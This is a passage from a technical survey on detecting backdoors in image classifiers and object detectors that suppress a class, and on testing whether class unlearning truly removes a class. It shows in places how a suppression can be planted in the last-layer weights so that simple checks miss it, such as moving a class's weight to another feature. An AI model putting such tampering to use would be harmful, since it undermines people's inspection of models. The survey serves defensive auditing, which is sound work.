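Wang and colleagues tested 288 models, a quarter of them clean, and DistScan classified 96.99% correctly on average. The table shows the results for an attack that makes objects of all classes disappear. VOC is a collection of photographs with 20 object classes, and COCO has 80.

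| Object detector and data | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, VOC | 100% | 0% |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 100% | 0% |
| YOLOv5, COCO | 100% | 5.6% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 88.9% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from only 18 models. The researchers also chose the threshold that maximized accuracy on these same models, so the figures are somewhat inflated. Accuracy also depended on the images used. For Faster R-CNN on VOC, average accuracy over three attacks was 96.3% with cropped pictures of single objects but 67.6% with whole photographs.

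ODSCAN, a trigger-inversion method for object detectors, detected none of the backdoored models. It assumes that a small trigger turns a specific victim class into a specific target class, but an attack that makes every object disappear has no specific victim or target class. ODSCAN also assumes that the trigger is a patch of one solid colour, and some of the triggers were not, so the missing target class may not be the only reason it failed.

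Wang and colleagues then added 360 models, some with an attack closer to class suppression, the one from *BadDet* that makes objects of a chosen class disappear. Models with this attack predicted the chosen class less often even on clean images. The mean AUROC over all the added attacks and designs was 0.87. AUROC is the probability that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

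The divergence combines all classes into one number, so it can hide the loss of a single class, much as overall accuracy does. If one of 20 equally common classes disappears from the predictions while the others keep their proportions, the divergence is about 0.018. With 80 classes it is about 0.004. An inspector should therefore also check each class separately to see whether its share of predictions is lower than in clean models of the same design.

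## Finding a suppressed class from the weights

An inspector who has a model's weights but no test images can still examine the last layer, which calculates the logit of class k from the class's row and bias:

z_k = w_k · h + b_k

A class can score lower than other classes because its bias is low, its weight row has a small norm, or its weight row points away from the features of its images.

Suppose a network has three features, and a typical cat photograph gives h = (2, 1, 0). The row for "dog" is (0, 2, 0) with a bias of 0, so the photograph's "dog" logit is 2. Each of the four changes in the table makes the network label the photograph "dog".

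| Change to "cat" | Row | Bias | Row length | Row average | "Cat" logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0.67 | 4 |
| Lower bias | (2, 0, 0) | −3.2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| Smaller row | (0.4, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.8 |
| Row turned away | (1.2, −1.6, 0) | 0 | 2 | −0.13 | 0.8 |
| Weight moved to another feature | (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 0.67 | 0 |

Checking the biases finds only the lowered bias. Comparing row lengths finds the smaller row, and comparing row averages finds both the smaller row and the turned row. None of these checks finds the moved weight, because (0, 0, 2) contains the same numbers as (2, 0, 0) in a different order. To find it, an inspector has to know which features cats produce. Turned rows also occur in practice. When Mai and colleagues forced all rows to the same length, fine-tuning still suppressed the absent classes.

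Adding the same vector to every row adds the same amount to every logit, so the predicted labels stay the same, but the lengths of the rows change. An inspector should therefore subtract the average row from each row before comparing lengths.

### Working out which class a model has forgotten

The evidence most closely related to suppression comes from privacy research. In *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (April 2026), Zheng, Chen and colleagues investigated whether an outsider with only the finished model can tell which class its owner has removed. They developed one method that uses the model's parameters and another that uses reconstructed inputs.

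The parameter method compares the suspect model's last layer with newly trained ones. The outsider copies the model's feature extractor, freezes it, and trains many new last layers on small datasets, some from classes the model kept and others from the forgotten class. The outsider then takes the dot product of each new layer's weights with the suspect model's last-layer weights. In a simplified setting with squared-error loss and uncorrelated features, the trained weights equal the average of label times features. Layers trained on the same classes then have a positive dot product, while layers trained on classes with perpendicular features have a dot product of zero. Another version uses a decision tree to classify the differences between the weights.

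This method requires the weights and a small amount of training data. In the derivation, the data include examples of the forgotten class. An inspector who has those examples can measure the class's recall directly.

The reconstruction method needs no data. For each class, it starts with several images of random noise and adjusts them by gradient descent to maximize the model's confidence in that class. Penalties discourage extreme pixel values and rough textures. The outsider keeps the best result for each class and records the probabilities the model assigns to it. The reconstructions from these networks still look like noise to a person, but the model assigns high confidence to those of the classes it kept and clearly lower confidence to those of a forgotten class. Zheng and colleagues flag a class if its highest probability is more than a chosen number of standard deviations below the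 average for all classes.

If the outsider can see only the output probabilities, they can use a genetic algorithm instead of gradient descent. It keeps the images that score best for a class, combines them, adds random changes and repeats.

The researchers tested small networks on four ten-class datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the datasets, for models that had forgotten one class.

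| How the model forgot the class | Dot product | Decision tree | Reconstruction with weights | Reconstruction from outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without it | 90.8 | 93.8 | 99.8 | 78.5 |
| Further training on other classes | 84.8 | 90.3 | 100 | 78.8 |
| Training on it with random labels | 89.1 | 92.5 | 100 | 77.4 |
| Subtracting its recorded weight updates | 84.8 | 90.9 | 100 | 76.3 |
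| Training to raise its loss | 81.5 | 90.3 | 92.5 | 77.9 |

These figures look better than they are because the study compares them with 50% for guessing. It measures success as the share of classes correctly identified as forgotten or not forgotten. If one class in ten is forgotten, answering "not forgotten" every time is already right for 90% of classes. Reconstruction from outputs scores below this 90%, and the decision tree scores barely above it. The baseline for the parameter methods is less clear, because one of the study's illustrations uses equal numbers of both kinds of newly trained layer. Reconstruction with the weights does much better than either baseline, with an average of 98.5%, or about one wrongly identified class for every seven models.

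Reconstruction with the weights did worst on models trained to raise the class's loss. This training left the class with more recall than the other methods on CIFAR-10 (17%) and SVHN (29%), which may be why its reconstructions were harder to tell apart. Reconstruction also failed once a model had forgotten more than four of the ten classes, probably because low confidence no longer stood out.

Because the threshold is measured in standard deviations, a small, harmless difference between classes can look as extreme as a large one. If nine classes reach a probability of 99%, the tenth is exactly three standard deviations below the average whether it reaches 30% or 98%. The success rates cover only models that had forgotten something, so they do not show how often the test would flag an ordinary model.

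These results apply directly to always-on suppression, because further training on other classes and training with false labels are both ways to implant it. Reconstruction may miss suppression implanted by lowering a bias. If the best reconstruction of a class leads each of nine other classes by 12 logits, lowering the class's bias by 3 reduces its probability only from 99.99% to 99.9%. Reconstruction should also miss triggered suppression, because the model still recognises the class when the trigger is absent. Zheng and colleagues tested neither case, so both limits are inferences.

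### A row average that is too high

Most other work on last layers looks for the target class of an ordinary backdoor. An early example is *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021), which bases its detector on how training moves the rows. Each class's row moves towards the features of that class's images. The row of a backdoor's target class also moves towards the features of triggered images from every other class. Since features are usually zero or positive, the target row should end up with an unusually high average.

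The detector calculates the average weight of each row and applies Dixon's Q test, a test for a single outlier in a small sample:

Q = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest)

With eight classes, a Q above 0.468 indicates an outlier at 90% confidence. The test requires no images and almost no computing.

Fields and colleagues tested it on 174 backdoored and 502 clean models from the TrojAI programme, which covered seven families of image network. When the trigger was a small coloured polygon, the test missed 2% of backdoored models and flagged 3.8% of clean ones at a threshold of 0.38. Backdoored models were harder to detect when the trigger was a photo filter applied to the whole image. For these, the paper's text gives a miss rate of 2% and a false-alarm rate of 9%, but its table of error rates gives a miss rate of 16.3% at the same false-alarm rate. On traffic signs, the test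 separated 40 backdoored models from 20 clean ones without error.

The test failed on a network that estimates a person's age from a photograph. The backdoor had raised the average of the target row and lowered the others, as expected. But that row's average was already abnormally low in the clean version of the network, so the increase did not make it the largest. The clean network is more instructive for detecting suppression, because it shows that a row's average can be abnormally low without an attack.

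Later results were mixed. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) examined models that label program code as defective or not, with backdoors triggered by renamed variables. The weights of the two classes showed no major shift, even in four models where only the last layer had been trained on the poisoned data. The backdoors worked on more than 60% of triggered inputs. Because these models have only two classes, the negative result applies directly to triggered suppression. Dixon's test would not have helped, because Q is always 1 when there are only two rows.

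### Many statistics, or random features

Two detectors from May 2026 use more of the information in the last layer. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* that backdoors raise the target row's average in some networks, raise its bias in others, and in others change only the shape of the distribution of its weights. Their detector, DFBScanner, therefore calculates up to 62 indicators for each class, including the row's average, variance and length, its bias, its similarity to other rows, and how far each of these values lies from those of the other classes.

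DFBScanner averages the indicators into one score per class. It then uses cosine similarity to compare the list of scores with the average list from clean models of the same design. If the similarity is too low, it reports a backdoor and identifies the class with the highest score as the target.

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin et al., 2026) presents HTell, which skips the feature extractor and feeds random features into the final classification layers. A backdoor tends to enlarge the region of feature space that the model assigns to the target class, so the model assigns random features to that class too often. For most designs, HTell averages each class's probability over all the random inputs and flags the model if the highest average exceeds a threshold.

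The researchers chose the random features to suit each network. Where real features are never negative, they mostly drew each one uniformly between 0 and 1. Where features can have either sign, they used a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero.

The two studies covered 12 and 14 network designs, from small convolutional networks to vision transformers, and each study tested about 20 attacks. The triggers included patches, faint overlays and image distortions, and some attacks edited the weights directly. The table gives the main results, including the DFBScanner team's retest of the 2021 row-average test.

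| Detector | Backdoored / clean models | Backdoors found | Clean models flagged | CIFAR-10 only: found / flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row average, retested | 1,200 / 210 | 64.1% | 11.4% | 56.7% / 7.6% |
| DFBScanner | 4,320 / 382 | 97.2% | 4.2% | 90.2% / 7.1% |
| HTell | 4,850 / 426 | 99.0% | 2.1% | 97.4% / 2.7% |

DFBScanner took about one millisecond per model, and HTell took about 13. On CIFAR-10, DFBScanner found only 66% of backdoors in a small six-layer convolutional network and 80% in VGG-16. The DFBScanner paper attributes these rates to the anomaly being spread over several final layers.

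Both detectors need practice models to set their thresholds. DFBScanner used 160 clean and 864 backdoored models, and HTell used 85 and 485. The backdoors were ordinary ones with target classes, so the thresholds and choices of indicator may not suit suppression. When the practice set contained only half of the attacks, DFBScanner still found 88% of backdoors on CIFAR-10 and at least 96% on the larger datasets.

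These are strong results for image networks of moderate size. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* found that weight analysis worked best on smaller models when reference models were available. The method was far less effective on large, complex models, where the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant.

### Looking for a low outlier instead

None of these studies tried to find a single suppressed class, so how the detectors would perform has to be inferred from how they work.

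Fields and colleagues' argument has a natural mirror image. Training only moves an absent class's row away from such non-negative features, so its average should fall. But the usual test would not notice. Suppose a model's row averages, in thousandths, run from 1.0 and 0.6 at the top to −0.8 and −1.0 at the bottom. Q is 0.2. If the lowest average falls to −5.0, the range grows and Q drops to 0.07, so the model looks even more normal than before. A reversed test would use

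Q_low = (second smallest − smallest) / (largest − smallest)

which rises from 0.1 to 0.7. This should work for a class that was absent during a long round of training. After a short round the change may be too small, and the clean age classifier shows that a low outlier can also be innocent.

Triggered suppression is harder to find. For example, if a trigger raises one of 512 features by 10, changing the victim's weight on that feature from 0 to −1 makes the trigger lower the victim's logit by 10. The average of the victim's weight row changes by only 0.002.

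DFBScanner's comparison with clean models should detect both unusually low and unusually high class scores. If ten classes normally have equal scores, the cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.949 when one score drops to zero, and to 0.965 when one score doubles. But with 1,000 classes, a score of zero lowers the similarity only to 0.9995, a change that ordinary variation could hide. DFBScanner could also name the wrong class, because it picks the one with the highest score. Some of its indicators rise for unusually low values and others fall, so a suppressed class could get almost any score. An inspector should instead look for the class whose score differs most from its value in clean models.

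For HTell, a short calculation shows which kinds of suppression random features can reveal. If the model has a single last layer with d features, each drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the average feature is ½ and the average logit of class k is

½ (w_k1 + … + w_kd) + b_k

The average logit is the row average multiplied by d/2, plus the bias. In the cat example, it is normally 1. It falls to −2.2 with the lower bias, 0.2 with the smaller row and −0.2 with the row turned away, but stays at 1 with the moved weight. If the random features are centred on zero, the weights' contributions average to zero and only the bias is left, so averaging logits is no better than reading the biases.

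HTell averages probabilities, which makes a low outlier harder to detect than a high one. With 200 classes, the average response is 0.5%. A target class can rise almost to 100%, but a suppressed class can fall only 0.5 percentage points below the average, and some normal classes may already be close to zero. Averaging the logits would avoid this limit.

The closest test of a method that works in both directions used "all-to-all" backdoors, in which the trigger makes the model label each class as the next one on the list. Every class then loses its own triggered images and gains another's. A variant of HTell, which compares the whole list of responses with that of clean models, found 693 of 700 backdoored models and flagged 8 of 210 clean ones. DFBScanner found all 120 backdoored models in its own test. A model with one suppressed class would differ from clean models in only one or two places,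 so these rates probably overstate what an inspector could expect.

HTell's developers also fed random noise to object detectors with backdoors that make objects disappear. They found a clear difference in the number of valid boxes between clean and backdoored models, but did not report a detection rate.

### Innocent reasons for a low row

The most common innocent cause of a short row is a shortage of training examples. *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2019) found that after ordinary training, the length of a class's row correlates with its number of examples. *Long-Tailed Recognition via Weight Balancing* (Alshammari, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also found longer rows for common classes, which can make a model predict rare classes too seldom, as suppression would. Limiting the size of the weights during training made the row lengths more even and raised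 overall accuracy from 38.4% to 53.4%.

An inspector who knows the number of training examples in each class can check whether a row is short compared with those of equally common classes, which is more suspicious than being short overall. If only the model is available, the pattern across classes may help. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) analysed a simplified network trained on common and rare classes. Once the imbalance was large enough, the rows of all the rare classes became identical, and the network gave these classes equal probabilities on every input. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model* (2024) derives the exact imbalance at which this happens from the number of examples and the training settings. Several short rows that nearly coincide therefore point towards imbalance, while a single short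 row could come from one rare class or from tampering.

Another check is to retrain a copy of the last layer on equal numbers of examples from each class. The 2019 study found that this makes row lengths more similar. Retraining can also repair deliberate suppression, so a successful repair shows that the problem was in the last layer but not whether it was deliberate.

Naturally difficult classes are a separate problem, and none of these studies measured their rows. Training normally brings a class's average predicted probability close to its share of the training examples, even if the class is difficult or rare, so comparing the two is one way to tell a difficult class from a suppressed one. A classifier may confuse many cats with dogs, but if a tenth of its training images are cats, its average probability of "cat" over all those images should be close to 10%. If someone later lowers the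 bias for "cat", the average falls below that share.

The check requires the training data or a similar sample with known class shares, but no labels on individual images. It is only approximate if training stopped early or penalized the biases. It also misses suppression already in the training data. If someone labelled half of the cats "dog" before training, the average probability of "cat" will match the reduced share of "cat" labels.

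### Trying to revive a suspected class

Once an inspector suspects a particular class, repairing its row can help show what is wrong. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (September 2026), Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri described a repair that uses only the model and the name of the class. They generate random feature vectors and sort them by the label the last layer gives them. For each of the other classes, they keep the highest-confidence vectors as examples of that class. They take the lowest-confidence vectors, which probably lie near the boundaries between classes, and relabel them as the suspected class. They then retrain only the last layer on this artificial data.

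The relabelled vectors do not have to resemble real examples. The researchers show that the vectors' contribution to one training step raises the suspected class's average lead over another class if the vectors' mean points in roughly the same direction as the mean of the suspected class's real features. This alignment must be strong enough to outweigh an approximation error.

They tried the repair on models that had gone through class unlearning and on control models trained without the class. The table gives the average recall on the class after the repair, in percent, for ResNet-18. Before the repair, the average recall was at most 3.4% in every case. TinyImageNet is a 200-class selection of small ImageNet pictures.

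| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, trained without the class | 32.7 | 46.7 | 39.4 |
| Unlearned with DELETE | 95.2 | 61.4 | 33.8 |
| Unlearned with Bad Teacher | 96.2 | 97.1 | 44.2 |
| Unlearned with Negative Gradient+ | 23.1 | 69.3 | 30.6 |

Recovering a class is weak evidence that the model had learned it, because a control model that had never seen the class still reached 33% to 47% recall after the repair. Features learned from other classes can partly separate a new one. On CIFAR-10, recall was much higher after DELETE and Bad Teacher than in the control, which is good evidence that these methods had left the class's features largely in place. On TinyImageNet, recall after DELETE was no higher than in the control. The repair also lowered accuracy on the other classes, by about 3 points for the CIFAR-10 control and 6 for the TinyImageNet control.

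The repair needs no images, but measuring how much recall it recovers requires labelled examples of the class. An inspector also needs a control model trained without that class.

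## Whether the hidden features still contain the class

A classifier that never outputs "cat" may have lost the features that distinguish cats, or it may still compute them but not use them in the last layer. Knowing which helps an inspector work out what happened to the model, because lowering a bias or editing the last layer leaves the features unchanged, while training the whole network can damage them.

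Most of the evidence comes from class unlearning, where researchers remove a class, usually for privacy, and then check how much of it is left. If the other classes keep their recall, the result is always-on suppression.

### Testing the features directly

An inspector with the weights and some labelled images can run the images through the feature extractor and ignore the model's last layer. A clustering test assigns each test image to the class with the nearest average features, as Mai and colleagues did after fine-tuning. A linear probe trains a new last layer on the unchanged features, using labelled images of every class, including the victim class. High recall for the victim class in either test means that the features still separate it from the others.

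Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) applied both tests to models after class unlearning in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*. The table shows ResNet-18's recall on the removed class, in percent.

| Model | CIFAR-10: own label | Linear probe | Nearest average | CIFAR-100: own label | Linear probe | Nearest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 74.4 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Control, trained without the class | 0 | 77.4 | 47.1 | 0 | 85.2 | 70.4 |
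| Random Label | 0 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 0 | 79.0 | 87.2 |
| SalUn | 0 | 92.6 | 93.7 | 0 | 77.8 | 85.6 |
| SCRUB | 0 | 74.8 | 55.3 | 0.2 | 72.4 | 72.4 |
| NegGrad+ | 0 | 67.1 | 52.0 | 0 | 67.2 | 41.4 |

Random Label trains the model on the class with random labels, and SalUn does the same but changes only the weights that matter most to the class. SCRUB trains the model to move its outputs away from the original model's on that class and keep them close on the rest. NegGrad+ raises the loss on the class while keeping it low elsewhere.

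As in the earlier repair experiments, the control, a network that had never seen the class, could still separate much of it. A probe on its features recognised 77% of the class's images on CIFAR-10. A probe result of 75% after SCRUB is therefore no evidence that the class survived, while 92% after Random Label is. On CIFAR-100 the control's probe scored higher than the original model's, so the probe could not show that any of these models had kept the class. Random Label and SalUn still scored well above the control on the clustering test.

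A fair control has the same design as the suspect model and is trained the same way on the same data, minus the victim class. The inspector tests both models with the same images. The control must also start from weights that have not learned the class, but many image classifiers start as networks pretrained on a huge collection that probably contained it.

### Comparing a row with its class

Labelled examples also expose changes to the last layer that row lengths and averages miss. In a thoroughly trained network, the weight row of class k usually points in almost the same direction as the class's average features μ_k, once the average over all classes, μ_G, has been subtracted. Gao and colleagues measure the mismatch as

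| w_k / |w_k| − (μ_k − μ_G) / |μ_k − μ_G| |

which is 0 if the two directions agree, 1.41 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite. On CIFAR-10, unlearning increased the mismatch for the removed class and barely changed it for the others. For an idealised network with fixed features, they prove that raising the loss on a class turns its row to point exactly away from the class's average.

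In the earlier example, a cat photograph has the features (2, 1, 0) and the normal "cat" row is (2, 0, 0). Ignoring μ_G for simplicity, the angle between them is 27°. It grows to 80° if the row is turned away and to 90° if the row's weight is moved to another feature. No check on the weights alone could detect this last change. Lowering the bias or shortening the row leaves the angle at 27°, but simpler checks detect those changes.

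### Relearning from five images

A more demanding test asks how little it takes to bring the class back. Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, needed only five images of the removed class and access to the weights. They average the images' features into a prototype p and build a new row from it:

w_new = α p / |p| + (1 − α) w_old

The bias moves towards zero in the same way. The researchers choose α, between 0 and 1, so that accuracy on the other classes falls by at most one percentage point. No other weights change.

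If the five cat photographs average (2, 1, 0), the prototype row is about (0.89, 0.45, 0). With α = 1, a typical cat's "cat" logit becomes 2.24, just above its "dog" logit of 2. A dog with the features (0, 2, 0) gets 4 for "dog" and only 0.89 for "cat", so it keeps its label. The method works only if cats have similar features. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same few images mostly failed to restore the class, so a failed fine-tuning attempt is weak evidence that the hidden features no longer contain the class.

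Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, whose method of repair without images is described earlier, reran the five-image test on their own models. The table gives CIFAR-10 recall, in percent, before and after the test.

| How the model lost the class | Original study | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Control, trained without it | 0 → 58.7 | 0 → 10.5 |
| DELETE | 0 → 83.8 | 0 → 75.9 |
| SalUn | 0 → 95.3 | 8.4 → 44.4 |
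| Boundary Shrink | 3.8 → 73.0 | 13.0 → 40.9 |
| Random Label | 0.8 → 64.1 | 12.8 → 41.5 |
| Learn to Unlearn | 0.6 → 22.3 | 8.7 → 24.8 |
| Negative Gradient | 0.2 → 2.5 | 7.5 → 25.0 |

DELETE left the class easy to recover in both studies. Learn to Unlearn ended at almost the same recall in both. That recall was far below the control in one study and more than twice the control in the other, so it would have led to opposite conclusions.

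Ha and colleagues measured recall on training images of one randomly chosen class, averaged over three experiments. The rerun used test images and covered all ten classes. Using training images raises recall for the unlearned models, which were once trained on those images, but it cannot explain the gap between the controls, which were trained on neither set. The choice of class is not enough to explain it either, since the rerun's control never exceeded 17.8% on any class. Differences in training or in the choice of α probably account for much of the gap. An inspector should therefore train a control for each case rather than rely on a published figure.

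Low recovery can also mean that the whole network is damaged. On CIFAR-100, where Ha and colleagues removed ten classes at once, recall of those classes after Boundary Shrink rose only from 7.1% to 8.8%. But training-image accuracy on the other 90 classes had fallen from nearly 100% to 12.9%. Boundary Expand left the other 90 classes intact, and five images per class completely restored the removed ones.

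### Measuring the excess over a control

Dehghani and colleagues combine recovery and side effects into one relearning score. Let F be the gain in recall on the removed class and R be 1 minus the loss of accuracy on the other classes, both as fractions. The score is their harmonic mean:

RS = 2RF / (R + F)

A repair that labels everything "cat" restores full recall but ruins R, so it scores badly. Subtracting the control's score for the same class gives the excess, ΔRS. The paper's average results for image-free repair on CIFAR-10 give a score of 0.96 for DELETE and 0.49 for the control, an excess of 0.47. The paper instead reports the worst case, the largest excess across all classes, which is 0.75 for DELETE.

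The "Finetune" models are the most relevant to suppression because they lost the class through further training on only the other classes. On CIFAR-10, the image-free repair raised their recall to 32.0% on average, compared with 32.7% for the control. Using five real images raised it to only 4.8%, compared with 10.5% for the control. In these tests, a class the model had learned and then lost looked the same as one it had never learned.

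On TinyImageNet, the image-free repair again restored no more recall in the suppressed model than in the control (37.8% against 39.4%). Repair with five real images restored 47.6% in the suppressed model and only 4.2% in the control, so an inspection using only the image-free repair would have missed the difference.

Results vary between methods partly because some leave the class's images more tightly clustered than others. For one CIFAR-10 class, Dehghani and colleagues' repair raised recall from 0 to 99.8% after Bad Teacher but only from 0.1% to 11.0% after Negative Gradient+. A plot of the features shows the class's images in a compact group after Bad Teacher and scattered among other classes after Negative Gradient+.

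### When a recovery test misleads

Recall can rise without real recovery. For example, a model that calls every image a cat has perfect recall on cats, so the test also needs images without the class. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, demonstrate the problem in a tiny network that compresses 16 input values into four internal ones and then reconstructs them. In their main experiments, two inputs, A and B, push the internal values in exactly opposite directions. They trained the network to stop reporting B while keeping the internal values fixed.

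Restoring the B output's old bias raised its AUROC for detecting B from 0.51, about the level of guessing, to 0.82. The output then detected 35.5% of inputs with B at a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Another change, which made negative scores positive, also increased the output but lowered the AUROC to 0.16, and the output responded more strongly to A than to B.

Hidden features can still contain information about a class when a probe fails to find it. When Samanta and colleagues let the internal values change and trained only the other 15 outputs, a linear probe's score for B fell from 0.87 to 0.51, no better than guessing. A more flexible classifier, built from decision trees, still scored 0.72, but a little random noise reduced that to 0.51 too, so the remaining signal was weak.

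B faded because it disturbed the reconstruction of the other inputs. When the researchers set B to zero throughout this training, its connection to the internal values kept its full strength, and the flexible classifier reached 0.93. Similarly, when a network is fine-tuned only on other classes, images of the absent class never appear, which may be one reason its features can remain usable. This is an inference from a network that had no classes or images. Real classes also share edges, colours and textures, so training on some can alter the features of others.

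### Tracing suppression to a feature

Probes show that a class is still present but not which features carry it. A single number inside a network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite these numbers as a list of new features, of which only a few are active for any one image. In its basic form, it minimises

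|h − ĥ|² + λ (|s_1| + |s_2| + …)

where h is the original list of numbers, s the new list and ĥ the reconstruction of h from s. The second term penalises every active feature, so the autoencoder has to describe each image with as few as possible. Many of the resulting features correspond to something a person can name.

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained one on ResNet-18 with Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Each class had one dominant feature. To weaken a feature, Flovik multiplies the last-layer weights on each original number h_j by

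max(0, 1 − α |c_j|)

where c_j is the contribution of the feature to h_j and α is the strength of the edit. Suppressing the "church" feature cut accuracy on churches to nearly zero and changed the other classes little. The result was the same in kind on a vision transformer, while on CIFAR-100, where classes share more features, the side effects were larger. Two other editing techniques suppressed classes about equally well, so the outward result does not identify the edit.

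The method also measures how much each image depends on the feature. The critical strength α_crit is the α at which the class's logit, without its bias, reaches zero. For small edits it is approximately

α_crit ≈ Σ w_j h_j / Σ |c_j| w_j h_j

If two numbers contribute 4 and −1 to the "church" logit and have |c_j| of 0.8 and 0.1, α_crit is 3 / (3.2 − 0.1), or about 0.97. The label usually changes before α_crit, when another class overtakes "church", so Flovik also records the strength at which half of the class's images are misclassified. The two thresholds were close in ResNet-18, but in the vision transformer the labels changed well before α_crit.

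Flovik used the measure to study edits, but the formula suggests it could also help detect them. Lowering a bias does not change α_crit, and neither does shrinking a whole row, because that divides the numerator and denominator by the same number. If a class has no recall but a normal α_crit, the likely cause would be its bias or row length. An abnormally low α_crit would suggest that the row no longer matches the features.

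In the unedited network, a feature for towers, shared by churches and old petrol pumps, suppressed the class "chain saw". Strengthening it lowered accuracy on chain saws, and weakening it raised accuracy slightly. This supports the earlier inference that suppressing features can arise without an attacker.

### Putting the old features back

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, turned sparse autoencoders into a test of unlearning. They began with a vision transformer pretrained on a large version of ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or Imagenette. For the removed class, they identified the autoencoder features most specific to it and replaced their values in the unlearned model:

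new value = unlearned value + 10 × (original value − unlearned value)

If the later layers then recognised the class, Jang and colleagues concluded that unlearning had only suppressed it. The procedure restored 63% to 96% of recall on birds after SalUn, depending on the layer, and 100% after Random Label.

However, the test also restored 96% to 99.6% in the control, which the researchers had retrained from the pretrained network without any birds. They attribute this to bird features that remained from pretraining. The test also supplies the missing information itself, by inserting values from the original model and amplifying the difference tenfold. High recovery therefore doesn't distinguish a suppressed class from one that the model never learned in fine-tuning.

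EU-K, a method that resets layers, allowed no recovery. Jang and colleagues count this as deletion, but it could also mean that the reset layers cannot use the inserted values.

### A trigger as a direction

With triggered suppression, the victim's clean images have normal features, so the question is what happens to the class when the trigger is present. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* for ordinary backdoors with a target class. They ran images through each network with and without the trigger, then averaged the differences between the internal values to get a single direction r that represents the trigger.

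Adding r to the internal values of clean images, at the most effective layer, sent 93.7% of them to the target class on average. Subtracting it from triggered images restored the original label in 53.8%. The researchers then removed the direction permanently from every weight matrix W that writes to the network's main data path:

W_new = W − r rᵀ W

where r has length 1. Zehavi and colleagues used the same kind of projection to make a face-recognition network lose a person, whereas here it makes the network lose the trigger. The table covers the 33 models whose backdoors originally worked at least 90% of the time, with percentages before and after the removal.

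| Data | Models | Triggered images given the target label | Triggered images given their true label | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6 → 0.3 | 2.3 → 84.6 | 95.4 → 93.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9 → 15.9 | 2.6 → 51.4 | 78.6 → 78.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 8 | 99.0 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 56.4 | 70.7 → 70.4 |

The removal failed only against a pattern blended into CIFAR-100 images. The recovered labels show that these networks could still identify most triggered images once the trigger's influence was gone. The trigger probably causes some of the remaining errors by distorting the image.

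Triggered suppression may work similarly, since the network has to represent the trigger to respond to it, but Karayalçin and colleagues did not test this. Their method requires the trigger, so it can explain a known attack but not discover one. They suspect that subtracting r in a late layer might stop the network from ever predicting the target class. Trying to repair an ordinary backdoor this way could therefore create always-on suppression, so the target class's recall needs checking afterwards.

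Their separate detector needs neither the trigger nor any images. It multiplies each class's last-layer row by the output weights of the early layers and counts how many results exceed a threshold t in absolute value. An unusually high count suggests a shortcut from an early layer straight to that class. With s_1 and s_2 as the highest and second-highest counts, the detector calculates

Z = (s_1 − s_2) / max(standard deviation of the other classes' counts, t)

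and reports a backdoor if Z is above 3. If the top counts are 40 and 10 and the standard deviation is 6, Z is 5.

The check takes about a minute per model. It easily detected two attacks with faint triggers: WaNet, which warps the image, and BPP, which slightly reduces its range of colours. A third attack with a faint trigger was borderline, and the check failed on patch triggers. The researchers tested a grid of thresholds and layer counts but did not report a detection rate for any single setting.

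The detector ignores signs, so a shortcut that lowers a class's logit counts as much as one that raises it. The detector might therefore find a victim class that has no over-predicted partner, which most detectors cannot do. This follows from the formula but has not been demonstrated in these experiments.

### Asking people to recognise a trigger

Some interpretability tools produce pictures for a person to judge. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) built an early benchmark for these tools by planting 12 backdoors in an ImageNet network (*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*). Four triggers were patches, such as a smiley face, and four were styles applied to the whole image, such as wood grain. The other four were real objects, such as a fork, which made the network classify the image as a cicada.

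The benchmark scores a tool by whether its pictures help people identify the trigger. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods that make these pictures from the network alone, plus two of their own. The best existing method adjusts an image generator's internal settings until the generator produces a patch that pushes the classifier towards a chosen class. The researchers concluded that the tools could still be much better, and launched a competition based on the benchmark.

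The researchers also tried 16 tools that highlight the parts of an existing image that influenced the network. Most struggled to outperform a simple edge detector at marking a patch, even though the images contained it.

All 12 backdoors have a target class, but four of them affect only one source class. For example, a green star makes the network label a wallet as an orangutan in 98% of cases, though the network was trained to ignore the star on other objects. This is close to triggered suppression of "wallet". The synthesis tools, however, search for whatever produces "orangutan". Detecting suppression that scatters wallets across several labels would again require a reversed search, for whatever moves the network away from "wallet", and the benchmark does not test this.

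### What recoverable features establish

If a class is clearly easier to recover from the suspect model's hidden features than from those of a matched control, the suspect model probably learned the class at some point. A shortage of training examples is then unlikely to explain why the model fails to predict it, so it makes sense to examine what happened to the model later.

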